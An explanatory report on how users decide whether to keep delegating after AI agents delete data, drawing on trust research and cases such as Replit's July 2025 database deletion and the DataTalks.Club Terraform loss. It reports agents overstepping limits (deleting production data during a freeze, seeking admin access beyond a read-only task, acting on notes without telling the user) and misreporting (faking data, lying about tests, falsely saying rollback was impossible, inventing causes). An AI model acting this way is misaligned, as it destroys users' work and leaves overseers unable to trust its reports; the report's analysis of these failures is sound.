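# Trust after an AI agent destroys data: how users decide whether to keep delegating

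## Handing operations to an agent, and what trust in it means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or changing files, as well as writing text. Software developers were the first to use agents widely, mostly to write and fix code, and many now also let them work on running systems and stored data. In 2025 and 2026, some of these agents deleted databases, project files and documents that their users needed. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. After such a loss, the user has to decide whether to keep giving the agent work, and if so, which work and under what limits.

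### How an agent comes to be able to delete data

A chatbot returns text, and nothing else changes until a person acts on it. An agent also has tools, which are functions that the underlying language model can call. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent as using tools to search for files, modify code and run commands in a terminal, then choosing its next step based on the results. The terminal matters most here because it lets the agent do much of what a user can do by typing a command, including deleting a folder or a whole database.

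To act on a database or a cloud service, the agent also needs a credential, meaning a password, key or access token. Developers commonly keep credentials for their programs in a configuration file inside the project, and an agent working in the same folder under the same user account can usually read that file. The service checks the credential and carries out the command, but it generally cannot distinguish an agent's command from a person's. Many credentials also permit far more than the task requires, and an agent may try to get wider access than the user asked for. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes such a case inside the company. An employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and an automated check stopped the agent after it chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

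Users rarely specify which commands an agent should run. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a request such as "fix a piece of code" gives the agent considerable discretion over how to do the task. The agent interprets the request, plans the steps, and decides what to report back. One failure the paper catalogues is "under-escalation", in which an agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking first.

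Vendors offer two kinds of control over an agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, such as which files they may change and whether they may use the network. The approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. The strictest policy requires a confirmation prompt, a request that the user approve an action beforehand, for every command outside a trusted set. The loosest policy is "never", and a user who combines it with no sandbox gives Codex full access to the machine. A rule that confines the agent to one local folder does not protect a remote database if the agent can use the network and has the password.

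Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar range of settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network; in auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place; and a bypass mode skips nearly all checks. By late November 2026, auto mode had become the default for interactive terminal sessions. The mode names can be misleading, because one mode that lets the agent accept its own file edits also lets it run the ordinary delete command inside the working folder without a prompt.

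Many people work with the approval prompts off. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Manual approval was still the default then, so these users had mostly chosen to turn it off. People who keep the prompts on tend to approve them out of habit.

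### Why a deletion is unlike a wrong answer

Software teams usually keep more than one copy of a system. Production is the live copy, which holds the data that real users depend on. Staging is a copy for testing changes before they go live, and developers often have further copies on their own machines. Restoring a deleted table takes an afternoon in staging, but in production the deletion may destroy customers' orders or accounts. The settings for staging and production can differ by a single address or password in a configuration file, so an agent can run a command on one that it meant for the other.

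Many hosting services also take database snapshots, which are copies of a database's contents at one moment. Restoring a snapshot brings back the data from that moment and loses any later changes. If the snapshots are stored in the same account as the database, a credential with enough permissions can delete both. An independent backup is a copy that would survive such a deletion.

A user may notice a wrong answer before it does any harm, but a deletion does harm immediately and can't be reversed without a usable copy. Anthropic accounts for reversibility in a scale for grading harm in real coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file, which the user can fully reverse, scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scores 10. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents on Anthropic's public interface, the company's own model classified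 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible. That category also includes actions such as sending an email to a customer, and some of the sampled actions may have been simulations.

Speed also matters, because a person who deletes records one at a time may notice the mistake after a few, while a single command can remove all of them in less time than it takes to read it. Deleting one record can also remove linked data. Databases often have rules under which removing a customer's record also removes the linked orders and invoices, and a service that keeps a second copy in sync will delete the data there too. In one incident that Anthropic reports from its own systems, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs software) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. An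 automated check caught the commands before they ran.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observe that most research on trust deals with systems that recommend or inform. With a system that sends emails or modifies files, the user must also judge whether it should have acted at all.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and ships' navigation systems. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of handing over a task or skipping the check afterwards. Lee and See link the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape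 intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as time, workload and other constraints allow.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. Lee and See call trust that falls short of it distrust, but undertrust is clearer because distrust can be justified. In their example of relying too much on automation, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of relying too little, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

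Lee and See take their terms for the behaviour itself from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people left to run it. Misuse in this sense doesn't require ill will, so it includes a developer leaving an unreliable agent unsupervised with a production database. Abandoning a dependable agent after a single failure may be disuse.

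It makes little sense to calibrate trust in an agent as a whole. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it follows the capabilities of each part of a system, and temporally specific when it follows changes in capability over time. An agent may be excellent at writing tests but poor at telling staging from production, and a new model version can make earlier experience a bad guide. Users seem to understand at least that trust should vary by task. The 20 students whom Pochampally and colleagues studied gave an agent wide freedom to find files and plan a schedule, but wanted it to ask before sending an email.

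Lee and See name three grounds for trust in automation. Performance is its record of reliability and competence. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A deletion can damage any of these. If an agent finishes two hundred tasks and then wipes a table, its performance record has one failure. If the user had told it to change nothing before it ran the command, the problem is in its process, and the two hundred successes are little evidence about that. Purpose is in question when a user leaves Claude alone to make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which goes beyond Anthropic's advice that users personally review its actions there. Lee and See add that trust with several grounds tends to be stable, while trust with only one can be fragile. A user who trusted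 the agent only because nothing had gone wrong yet has little other reason to trust it after a failure.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) offer a parallel model from the study of organisations in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They trace a party's trustworthiness to its ability (skill within a domain), its integrity (adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts) and its benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit). Lee and See match these to performance, process and purpose respectively. The model fits software only loosely, because Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties whom others perceive as having a will of their own, and Lee and See warn that automation has no intentions except those its designers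 built into it. Benevolence is therefore mostly a question about the vendor. Integrity applies better to agents. Pochampally and colleagues use the term for an agent's respect for the limits of what the user authorised, which can fail even when the work is good.

The two definitions of trust also differ in a way that affects the decision after a loss. A user may think an agent very likely to do a job well and still refuse to give it access to the only copy of the company's accounts. Such a user has a favourable attitude toward the agent but is unwilling to rely on it because the stakes are too high. Lee and See's definition is more useful here because it separates what a person expects from what the person does.

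A user's stated trust in an agent can differ widely from her willingness to delegate to it, as an invented case shows. Ines runs a booking site for a dozen small hotels. Her agent deletes a table of bookings, and she spends an evening restoring it. Asked how much she trusts the agent now, she says two out of five. The next week the hotels want a change to the bookings table by six o'clock. The job would take her four hours by hand and the agent fifteen minutes, so she gives it to the agent. Someone who saw only her rating would expect her to have stopped delegating, while someone who saw only her usage record might think she had forgiven the deletion. Mayer and colleagues allow for this when they write that a lack of alternatives can lead people to cooperate without trust. If Ines first copies the table to a place the agent cannot reach, she has less to lose, and her decision to delegate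 is even weaker evidence that she trusts it.

Lee and See note that operators may also trust automation but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to neglect automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

### Where the evidence comes from

What users say and what they do can easily differ, so it matters how a researcher learned about either. Public accounts by users are the richest source on real losses. Users who lose data often post the commands, the agent's replies and the vendor's response within days. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 4,367 described at least one failure of delegation. Those posts contained 6,623 separate instances, including 276 in which the agent took a consequential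 step without asking. Public accounts like these can establish that a failure happens, but they are close to useless for estimating how often, because users choose whether to post. People post about what is unusual or infuriating, while those whose agent worked, or who quietly stopped using it, mostly write nothing. When the same researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the ranking bore practically no relation to the one on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

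Surveys can reach people who would never post, but they depend on memory. Before showing any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific failure of delegation, and together they covered 14 of the 23 types in the researchers' catalogue. Once they had read short scenarios, at least some participants recognised each of the 23 types from experience. In the starkest case, excessive flattery and apology, nobody had mentioned the problem unprompted, but 81% of those who rated it had experienced it. Scenarios fix the memory problem, but a person who says that a deletion would make them less willing to delegate is still predicting their own behaviour.

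Laboratory experiments let researchers cause a failure on purpose and measure trust before and after it, which public accounts of failures don't allow. But the participants don't suffer a real loss. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, 20 computer science undergraduates used a real agent that could run commands and send messages, but the folders held invented documents, the email account was a test account, and each session lasted about 45 minutes. Much of the older work is even less like giving an agent access to accounts. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), most earlier studies kept the human as the decision maker, with AI assisting on tasks the researchers had picked. Lee and See had already urged care in applying laboratory results to workplaces, where trust grows out of long experience and the people and procedures around the machine.

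Some researchers get closer to ordinary work. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 professional developers use an agent on 33 open issues in software projects they had already contributed to. But the sessions ran for about an hour, mostly on the researchers' own computer, so they provide little evidence about what people do in the weeks after a failure. Usage logs record behaviour directly, over longer periods and for many more people. However, vendors own the logs, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data cover one provider and that it has limited sight of the systems its customers build. A log may show that a user turned the prompts back on in March and opened no sessions after April, but it will usually not show whether a lost database was the reason.

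## Finding out what was lost and whether it can be recovered

A user who finds that an agent has deleted something rarely knows at first how much is gone or whether a copy survives. The answers heavily influence later decisions about delegation, because spending an evening restoring files is a much smaller loss than redoing months of work.

### Stopping the agent and checking the records

The first step is to stop the agent, because any further work it does can make a recoverable loss permanent. Deleting a file often only marks its disk space as free, and the contents survive until new data overwrites them. Closing the conversation may not be enough, since commands the agent has already started and jobs it has queued can keep running. Revoking the credential it used is more reliable.

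Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, argues against asking an agent to undo damage it caused, citing a case involving Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user asked the agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and its move commands then destroyed the files one at a time. When the user asked for the files back, the agent searched for them in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly would not want such an agent even to attempt a repair, because it would base the recovery on the same mistaken picture of the system that caused the loss. The case rests on the user's own post, which the user later deleted.

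Once the agent is stopped, the user can check records that don't depend on it, such as the hosting service's list of snapshots, the database's command log, or the version history of a synchronised folder. It is best to open these through the provider's own website or to ask its support staff. If the agent has said that the data is unrecoverable, the way to test that claim is to try a restore.

A restore loses any changes made after the point it returns to, so it is safer to restore into a separate copy and count the records there than to overwrite the damaged system. A restore can also remove evidence. Replit's quick-start documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025), describes a rollback that returns the code, the database and the context of the conversation with the agent to an earlier point. A user who wants to work out later what happened should therefore save the conversation and the logs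 before restoring.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build and host software by describing what they want to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a non-engineer investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, set out to build a working commercial directory of business executives there in 30 days. He posted about the project almost daily on X, and most of what anyone knows about the case comes from those posts and their screenshots.

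The agent was causing problems well before the deletion. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day it had overwritten parts of the app on its own initiative while fixing bugs, produced fake reports and added people who did not exist. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* later put the number of invented records at 4,000. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on July 17 Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day hiding bugs behind fake data and had lied about the result of a unit test, an automatic check on a small piece of code.

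Lemkin had also told the agent to freeze, meaning it should change nothing without his explicit permission. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven such warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. On July 18 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database anyway. The database had held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. The agent could reach these records because Replit then gave each app a single database for both testing and live use. Lemkin had assumed that each use had its own database.

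The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he tried the rollback and it restored the data. Fortune and Gil both report that he recovered the data himself, while the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, quoting the magazine Fast Company, credits Replit. The two accounts may describe the same event, since Lemkin used a feature that Replit had built.

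Lemkin called the false statement a lie, and SFist (2025) reports that he thought the attempted cover-up was worse than the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent did not have access to the right internal documentation. If so, it may have had no information about rollback and produced a plausible answer anyway. The practical danger was the same in either case, and SaaStr says the statement nearly prevented the recovery, even though Replit's public documentation already described rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong.

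The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so some details remain unsettled. It also notes that "production" is a strong word for the database of an app that was days old. Nobody seems to dispute the deletion itself. Masad acknowledged on July 20 that an agent working in development had deleted data from a production database, and called this unacceptable.

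### What Lemkin did next

"I will never trust Replit again," Lemkin said, in a remark that TechSpot quotes. Yet on July 20 he answered Masad's list of planned changes with "Mega improvements - love it!" Replit promised him a refund and a review of the incident, and announced these changes to the product:

- Each app would get separate development and production databases, with the agent confined to the development one by default. Replit would move existing apps over automatically.
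- Checkpoints and restoring would improve, so that one click could return the code, the database and the conversation to an earlier state.
- The agent would get access to Replit's documentation, including the pages on recovery.
- A planning-only mode would let users discuss ideas with the agent while it could not change anything. This was still in development when Masad announced it.

SaaStr judged that the separate databases would have prevented the deletion entirely. It was less satisfied with the safeguards for the freeze. Planning mode lets a user talk to the agent safely, but once the agent is back in its ordinary mode, it could still change code that the user had told it to leave alone.

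On July 22 Lemkin said he would keep using Replit, for reasons that had little to do with trust. In a post that SFist reproduces, he wrote that he was not loyal to the company and "not even a fan at this point at all", but that the app still had advantages. The first was that he knew it; he had tried a competitor the day before. His stated trust no longer matched his reliance, much as in the invented case of Ines and the bookings table.

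He did change what he let the agent work on. Soon afterwards he reported three new apps in 30 days, all much simpler than the directory. He kept more than ten years of SaaStr articles on a separate WordPress site because, he wrote, he could not trust the agent with them. For a calculator based on about 4,000 venture deals, he did the statistics elsewhere and gave Replit only the finished tables. In the same article, SaaStr concedes that he had kept no manual backups before the deletion. The directory had still not launched after more than 100 hours of work.

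By late 2025 he was calling the same agent a member of the team. SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025) counts more than ten apps and over 750,000 uses, and attributes the change largely to the agent's ability to remember how earlier apps worked. He later stopped building new apps for about 90 days. SaaStr's *I Vibe Coded 10 Apps Used Almost a Million Times* attributes this break to exhaustion, and also says the tools had improved. Someone who saw only his usage logs could easily have mistaken the break for a delayed loss of trust.

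He gave his most considered verdict in May 2026, after an agent deleted the production database of another company, PocketOS. In SaaStr's *Tragedy Apps, Database Deletions, AI PR Pitches I Block on Sight* (2026), he advised readers to assume that an agent will eventually do something destructive. He added that SaaStr had hired human agencies three times to tidy its website, and each had begun by deleting the production copy. He therefore blamed access more than AI, and preferred Replit because it keeps the database, login system and hosting on one platform with its own backups. He also had a business reason to speak well of Replit, which was running sessions at his conference that month. Masad appeared on stage there (SaaStr, 2026).

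By August 2026, Lemkin had connected Anthropic's model Claude Fable to both his Google Drive and his Replit apps. In *The Agents, Episode 12, with Jason Lemkin and Amelia Lerutte*, he says the model found a document of loose ideas, treated them as instructions and rewrote an app's scoring algorithm without telling him. He noticed only because a message in Replit mentioned the document. He disconnected the model from both and went back to copying text between the two by hand. But he left other agents working on contracts, invoices and a marketing database of 450,000 people, where a person still has to approve each list of recipients before it is published.

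Over a little more than a year, distrust never led Lemkin to stop delegating, though he withdrew particular kinds of access when something went wrong. This is only one case, and it is unusual because he earns part of his living by writing and speaking about agents.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence of cause

Much of the attention to the Replit case came from screenshots in which the agent appeared to confess. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin's question to the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained the full accusation, including the missing permission and the freeze. The agent agreed, listed its violations and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its conduct, it gave itself 95 out of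 100.

A language model produces an answer like this as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. The conversation normally includes the commands the agent ran and their output, so the agent can often report those correctly. In a very long session it may get them wrong, because the software may have replaced the earlier messages with a summary. The conversation doesn't record the computation that led the model to choose one command over another. When a user asks why, the model has to produce a reason without that record, and it can draw on the many examples in people's apologies. People often say they "panicked" when they apologize, so a model's use of the word is no evidence that anything like panic occurred in it.

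Anyone could check that parts of the agent's confession were wrong. It said it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days, and the data turned out to be recoverable. Harshness does not make a confession more credible when a model is completing an apology its user asked for. A harsh confession can still seem more credible because people seldom exaggerate their own guilt.

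Experiments on simpler tasks support this caution. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

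The reasoning a model writes out before it answers can also omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A user who reads an agent's reasoning from just before a deletion may therefore find no mention of what led the agent to delete the data.

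Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a user demanding an explanation. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey artificially activated the concept of bread in the model's internal state before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and would invent a reason for it. The model's answer did draw on its own earlier internal state, so such reports are not pure invention. But the best models noticed an artificially planted concept only about a fifth of the time. Newer models may do better, although none of these experiments involved an agent explaining a deletion.

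SaaStr ran into the problem again in April 2026, this time with little at stake. An agent that ranked conference sessions left out one that belonged in the top ten. By SaaStr's account, the agent first blamed the software that supplied the list, then suggested that the staff must have asked for a filter. When they pushed back, it admitted that it had no clear record of the cause and had been "constructing a theory". SaaStr concluded that the agent had been lazy and stopped reading the list after 50 sessions. A log could confirm that the agent stopped there, but laziness as the reason is also only a theory.

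An agent's report is still useful because prompt notice of a deletion may save hours, and a list of affected files gives the user a place to start looking. But the user should check the provider's logs to confirm which command ran, when, and with which credential. The logs cannot confirm the agent's explanation of why it acted, so the user should not decide whether to delegate again based on that explanation.

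### Three losses in autumn 2026

Three cases from the autumn of 2026 ended very differently, mainly because of which copies survived.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message from the agent saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. The page check had found one wrong citation, and the agent had not yet edited anything. Claude asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, which keeps online copies of a folder, or whether it should try. IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) dates his post about the incident to November 6 and notes that the agent reported the deletion before he discovered it.

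Baude recovered everything. He used Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* (2026). Synchronisation alone would have deleted the online copy too. The story rests on Baude's own posts and screenshots, which don't establish how the deletion happened, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (2026) could not tell which Claude model he had used. The agent's explanation was "carelessness", which has the same weakness as "panicked".

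A developer who lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds had no such history to fall back on. The developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options and, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One task involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders stored elsewhere, in this case the live files. The agent wrote a script to clear out the old test copy. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script protected junctions at the top level but not those nested further down. It followed the nested ones and removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy.

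The project's history was stored in Git, the standard tool for recording successive versions of code, but Git kept it in a folder inside the project, and the script deleted most of that folder. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. The developer admitted to not having properly used GitHub, an online service that would have held a second copy of the history. Claude Code's own undo feature covers only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* explains, based on Anthropic's documentation, that the feature does not reverse deletions made by terminal commands. Commenters on Reddit suggested file-recovery software, but it is unclear whether this helped. All the figures come from one anonymous Reddit post, since deleted, and from the agent's own report within it.

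The third loss is the largest, and its cause is the least certain. In October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the premiere of a new season of the reality competition *The Challenge* from November 22 to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* relays the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

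TV4 confirmed the loss but disputed the cause. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster at first said it knew nothing about any involvement of AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent acting on its own was responsible and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Later the same day, TV4 said its investigation pointed to "the human factor" at Mastiff and not to AI. Without a published log, we can't tell whether TV4 or the newspaper's sources are right, so the case should not count as an established deletion by an agent.

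The raw footage survived, so nobody has to film the season again, but editors must cut all of it a second time. A list of surviving files would have made this loss look small, because nearly all the footage was still there and only the work of choosing and arranging it was gone. A user assessing a deletion should therefore estimate how long it would take to redo the lost work, as well as how many files are missing.

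The agents acted similarly in Baude's case and the developer's. Each person had assigned a limited task and lost files that were not part of it. Baude had everything by the end because Dropbox kept old versions where the agent's deletion did not reach them. The outcomes differed largely because of how each person stored files, so we can learn almost nothing from them about which agent was more reliable.

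### How getting the data back can mislead

Lemkin and Baude both had what researchers call a near miss, an event that could have caused lasting harm but did not. The relief people naturally feel afterwards may distort their judgement of the risk.

In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to assess a project manager whose spacecraft had launched with an undetected flaw. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, and only the outcome differed. In the first, the mission succeeded without incident. In the second, the flaw caused a problem that would have ended the mission if the spacecraft had not happened to be facing the sun at a helpful angle. In the third, the angle was less helpful and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager in the second version about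 as highly as the one in the first, and well above the one in the third, although only luck separated the near-miss from the loss.

In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to choose between driving on through a dust storm, which might wreck its wheels, and stopping to protect it. Some of them learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, and they chose to drive on more often than participants without that information. Dillon and Tinsley found that these near misses made the same probability of damage feel less dangerous to people, but did not lead them to calculate a lower probability.

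The two researchers and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in the storm season and deepwater oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

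For AI agents, this suggests that a user who recovers the data may remember that everything turned out fine and too easily give the agent the same access as before, though it is as likely as ever to delete something. Nobody appears to have tested this with users of AI agents, and the effect may be weaker for them. Participants in the experiments mostly read about a danger that had passed, whereas Lemkin spent part of a day believing that his database was gone, and the fright may push a person toward the "almost happened" reading. His later behaviour does not show clearly whether it did so for him. He kept his most valuable content away from the agent, which looks like added caution, but within a year or so other agents were working directly on his customer database. By then agents were also more capable, so complacency is only one possible reason.

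Feeling safer after a recovery can be reasonable, because a successful restore is evidence that the next deletion might be reversible too, though not that another deletion is less likely. Users can separate the two by asking what would have happened without the copy that saved them, and whether they knew about that copy beforehand. Lemkin did not know that the rollback would work, so for him the recovery was largely luck, even though Replit had built the feature on purpose. If he had tested a restore the week before, the same recovery would have shown that his precautions worked.

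## Deciding what was at fault

How much a user trusts an agent after it destroys data depends largely on what she thinks caused the loss. A developer who thinks she gave the agent the wrong password will probably change the password and carry on. If she thinks the agent ignored a clear instruction, she has a reason to take work away from it. The lost data may be the same in both cases, but only the second gives her grounds to expect the agent to do it again.

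Deletions usually happen because several things go wrong together, and the user, the vendor and the hosting company may each prefer to focus on a different one.

### Three questions about a cause

In psychology, an attribution is a person's judgement about why something happened. Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, use three dimensions of attribution from the psychologist Bernard Weiner to explain how one party can regain another's trust. Locus of causality is whether the cause lies in the party that failed or in its circumstances. Controllability is whether that party could have influenced the cause. Stability is whether the cause is likely to persist. The paper is theoretical and concerns people, so applying it to software takes some adjustment.

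For an agent, a cause "inside" the party means one in the model or in the software the vendor has built around it. If the cause lies outside, such as a credential that gave far too much access, the deletion is weak evidence against this particular agent, and switching to a competitor's agent would leave the danger in place. If the cause lies inside, the user still has to work out what kind of defect it was. The script that followed Windows junctions into a developer's live files suggests a lack of ability, perhaps confined to one type of task. An agent that deletes data after its user has forbidden all changes has a more general defect, one that affects every task in which the user relies on an instruction to restrain it.

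Controllability is the hardest of the three to apply to an AI agent. Most of us resent a colleague's mistake more if he could have avoided it by taking more care, but it is unclear what taking more care would mean for a language model. It is more useful to ask who could have prevented the deletion. If the user could have, she can change her setup and continue. If only the vendor could have, as with Replit's single database for testing and live use, she has to wait for the vendor's fix or take that work elsewhere. If nobody can reliably prevent it, she should delegate only work whose loss she could accept.

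The stability of a cause bears most directly on whether the deletion will happen again. A file missing from a new laptop is a temporary cause, while a credential with access to everything remains dangerous until someone restricts it. Stability is harder to judge with agents because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A user who repeats the request that led to a deletion may well get a harmless result, and may conclude that the deletion was a fluke. But a rare deletion can have a stable cause. If a model takes a destructive shortcut in one of every 500 cleanup jobs, it will presumably continue to do so at about that rate until the vendor changes the model or the user changes the conditions.

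Other people can also influence whether the cause of a violation seems stable. In two experiments, *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2021) found that an extensive apology made the cause seem less likely to recur. People then saw the offender as fairer and extended more trust. Compensation and structural change had the same effect. A structural change may remove the cause, but an apology written by a model does not change the model.

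### The DataTalks.Club deletion, link by link

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-hosting service, and its database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On the night of February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the database and the infrastructure around it. Grigorev described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his newsletter alexeyondata, and in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Both accounts are his own, and they differ in a few details.

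Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing what it has created. Its plan command compares the description with that file and lists the changes needed, its apply command makes them, and its destroy command removes everything the file lists. If the state file is missing, Terraform proceeds as if nothing had been built, even when the whole system is running.

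That evening Grigorev was setting up hosting for a second project, a website called AI Shipping Labs. He wanted to add it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, so the two could share a private network. Claude advised him to keep them separate. He declined because combining them would save him, by his estimate, $5 to $10 a month.

He was also working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. He had assumed that it was in online storage. When the agent ran Terraform's plan command, the output listed about a hundred resources to create, where Grigorev expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, so the agent began applying the plan without his approval while he was still taking this in. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicate resources.

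Grigorev asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. He told Rootly that he had also declared production off limits and asked to see the list first. The agent began deleting resources one by one. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, replacing the new state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. The old file listed the live platform's resources, so Terraform could now destroy them.

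The agent then proposed running the destroy command instead of deleting resources one by one, reasoning that the cleanest way to remove what Terraform had created was through Terraform. That would have been right with the earlier state file. Grigorev found the reasoning logical and let the command run. He learned what it had done when the course site stopped loading.

He seems to have approved the command only by not interrupting the agent, so "approved" is a little misleading. In the interview, the agent makes a suggestion and he silently agrees. In the newsletter post, the agent announces what it will do and he doesn't stop it. The permission checks were off, so the agent didn't need an answer. His timeline also mentions Terraform's "auto-approve" option, which skips Terraform's own confirmation prompt.

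At first he stayed calm, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. The event log listed the latest one, but he could not open it. Deleting the database had also deleted the automatic snapshots, which he had not known could happen. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill, and staff replied within 40 minutes. They found a copy that his console did not show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, he wrote, the records of older courses would have been lost permanently.

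The agent, Grigorev and the infrastructure could each have broken this chain in several places:

| Link | The agent | Grigorev | The infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two projects in one setup | Advised against it | Could have taken the advice | Had no barrier between the projects |
| Missing state file | Could have asked why a running system needed a hundred new resources | Could have moved the file first | Shared online storage would have given both laptops the same file |
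| Permission checks off | Had no part in this | Could have left them on | A credential without the right to delete would have limited the damage |
| Swapped state file | Could have unpacked the archive into a separate folder | Could have waited for the cleanup to finish | A separate state file for each project would have limited what the swap exposed |
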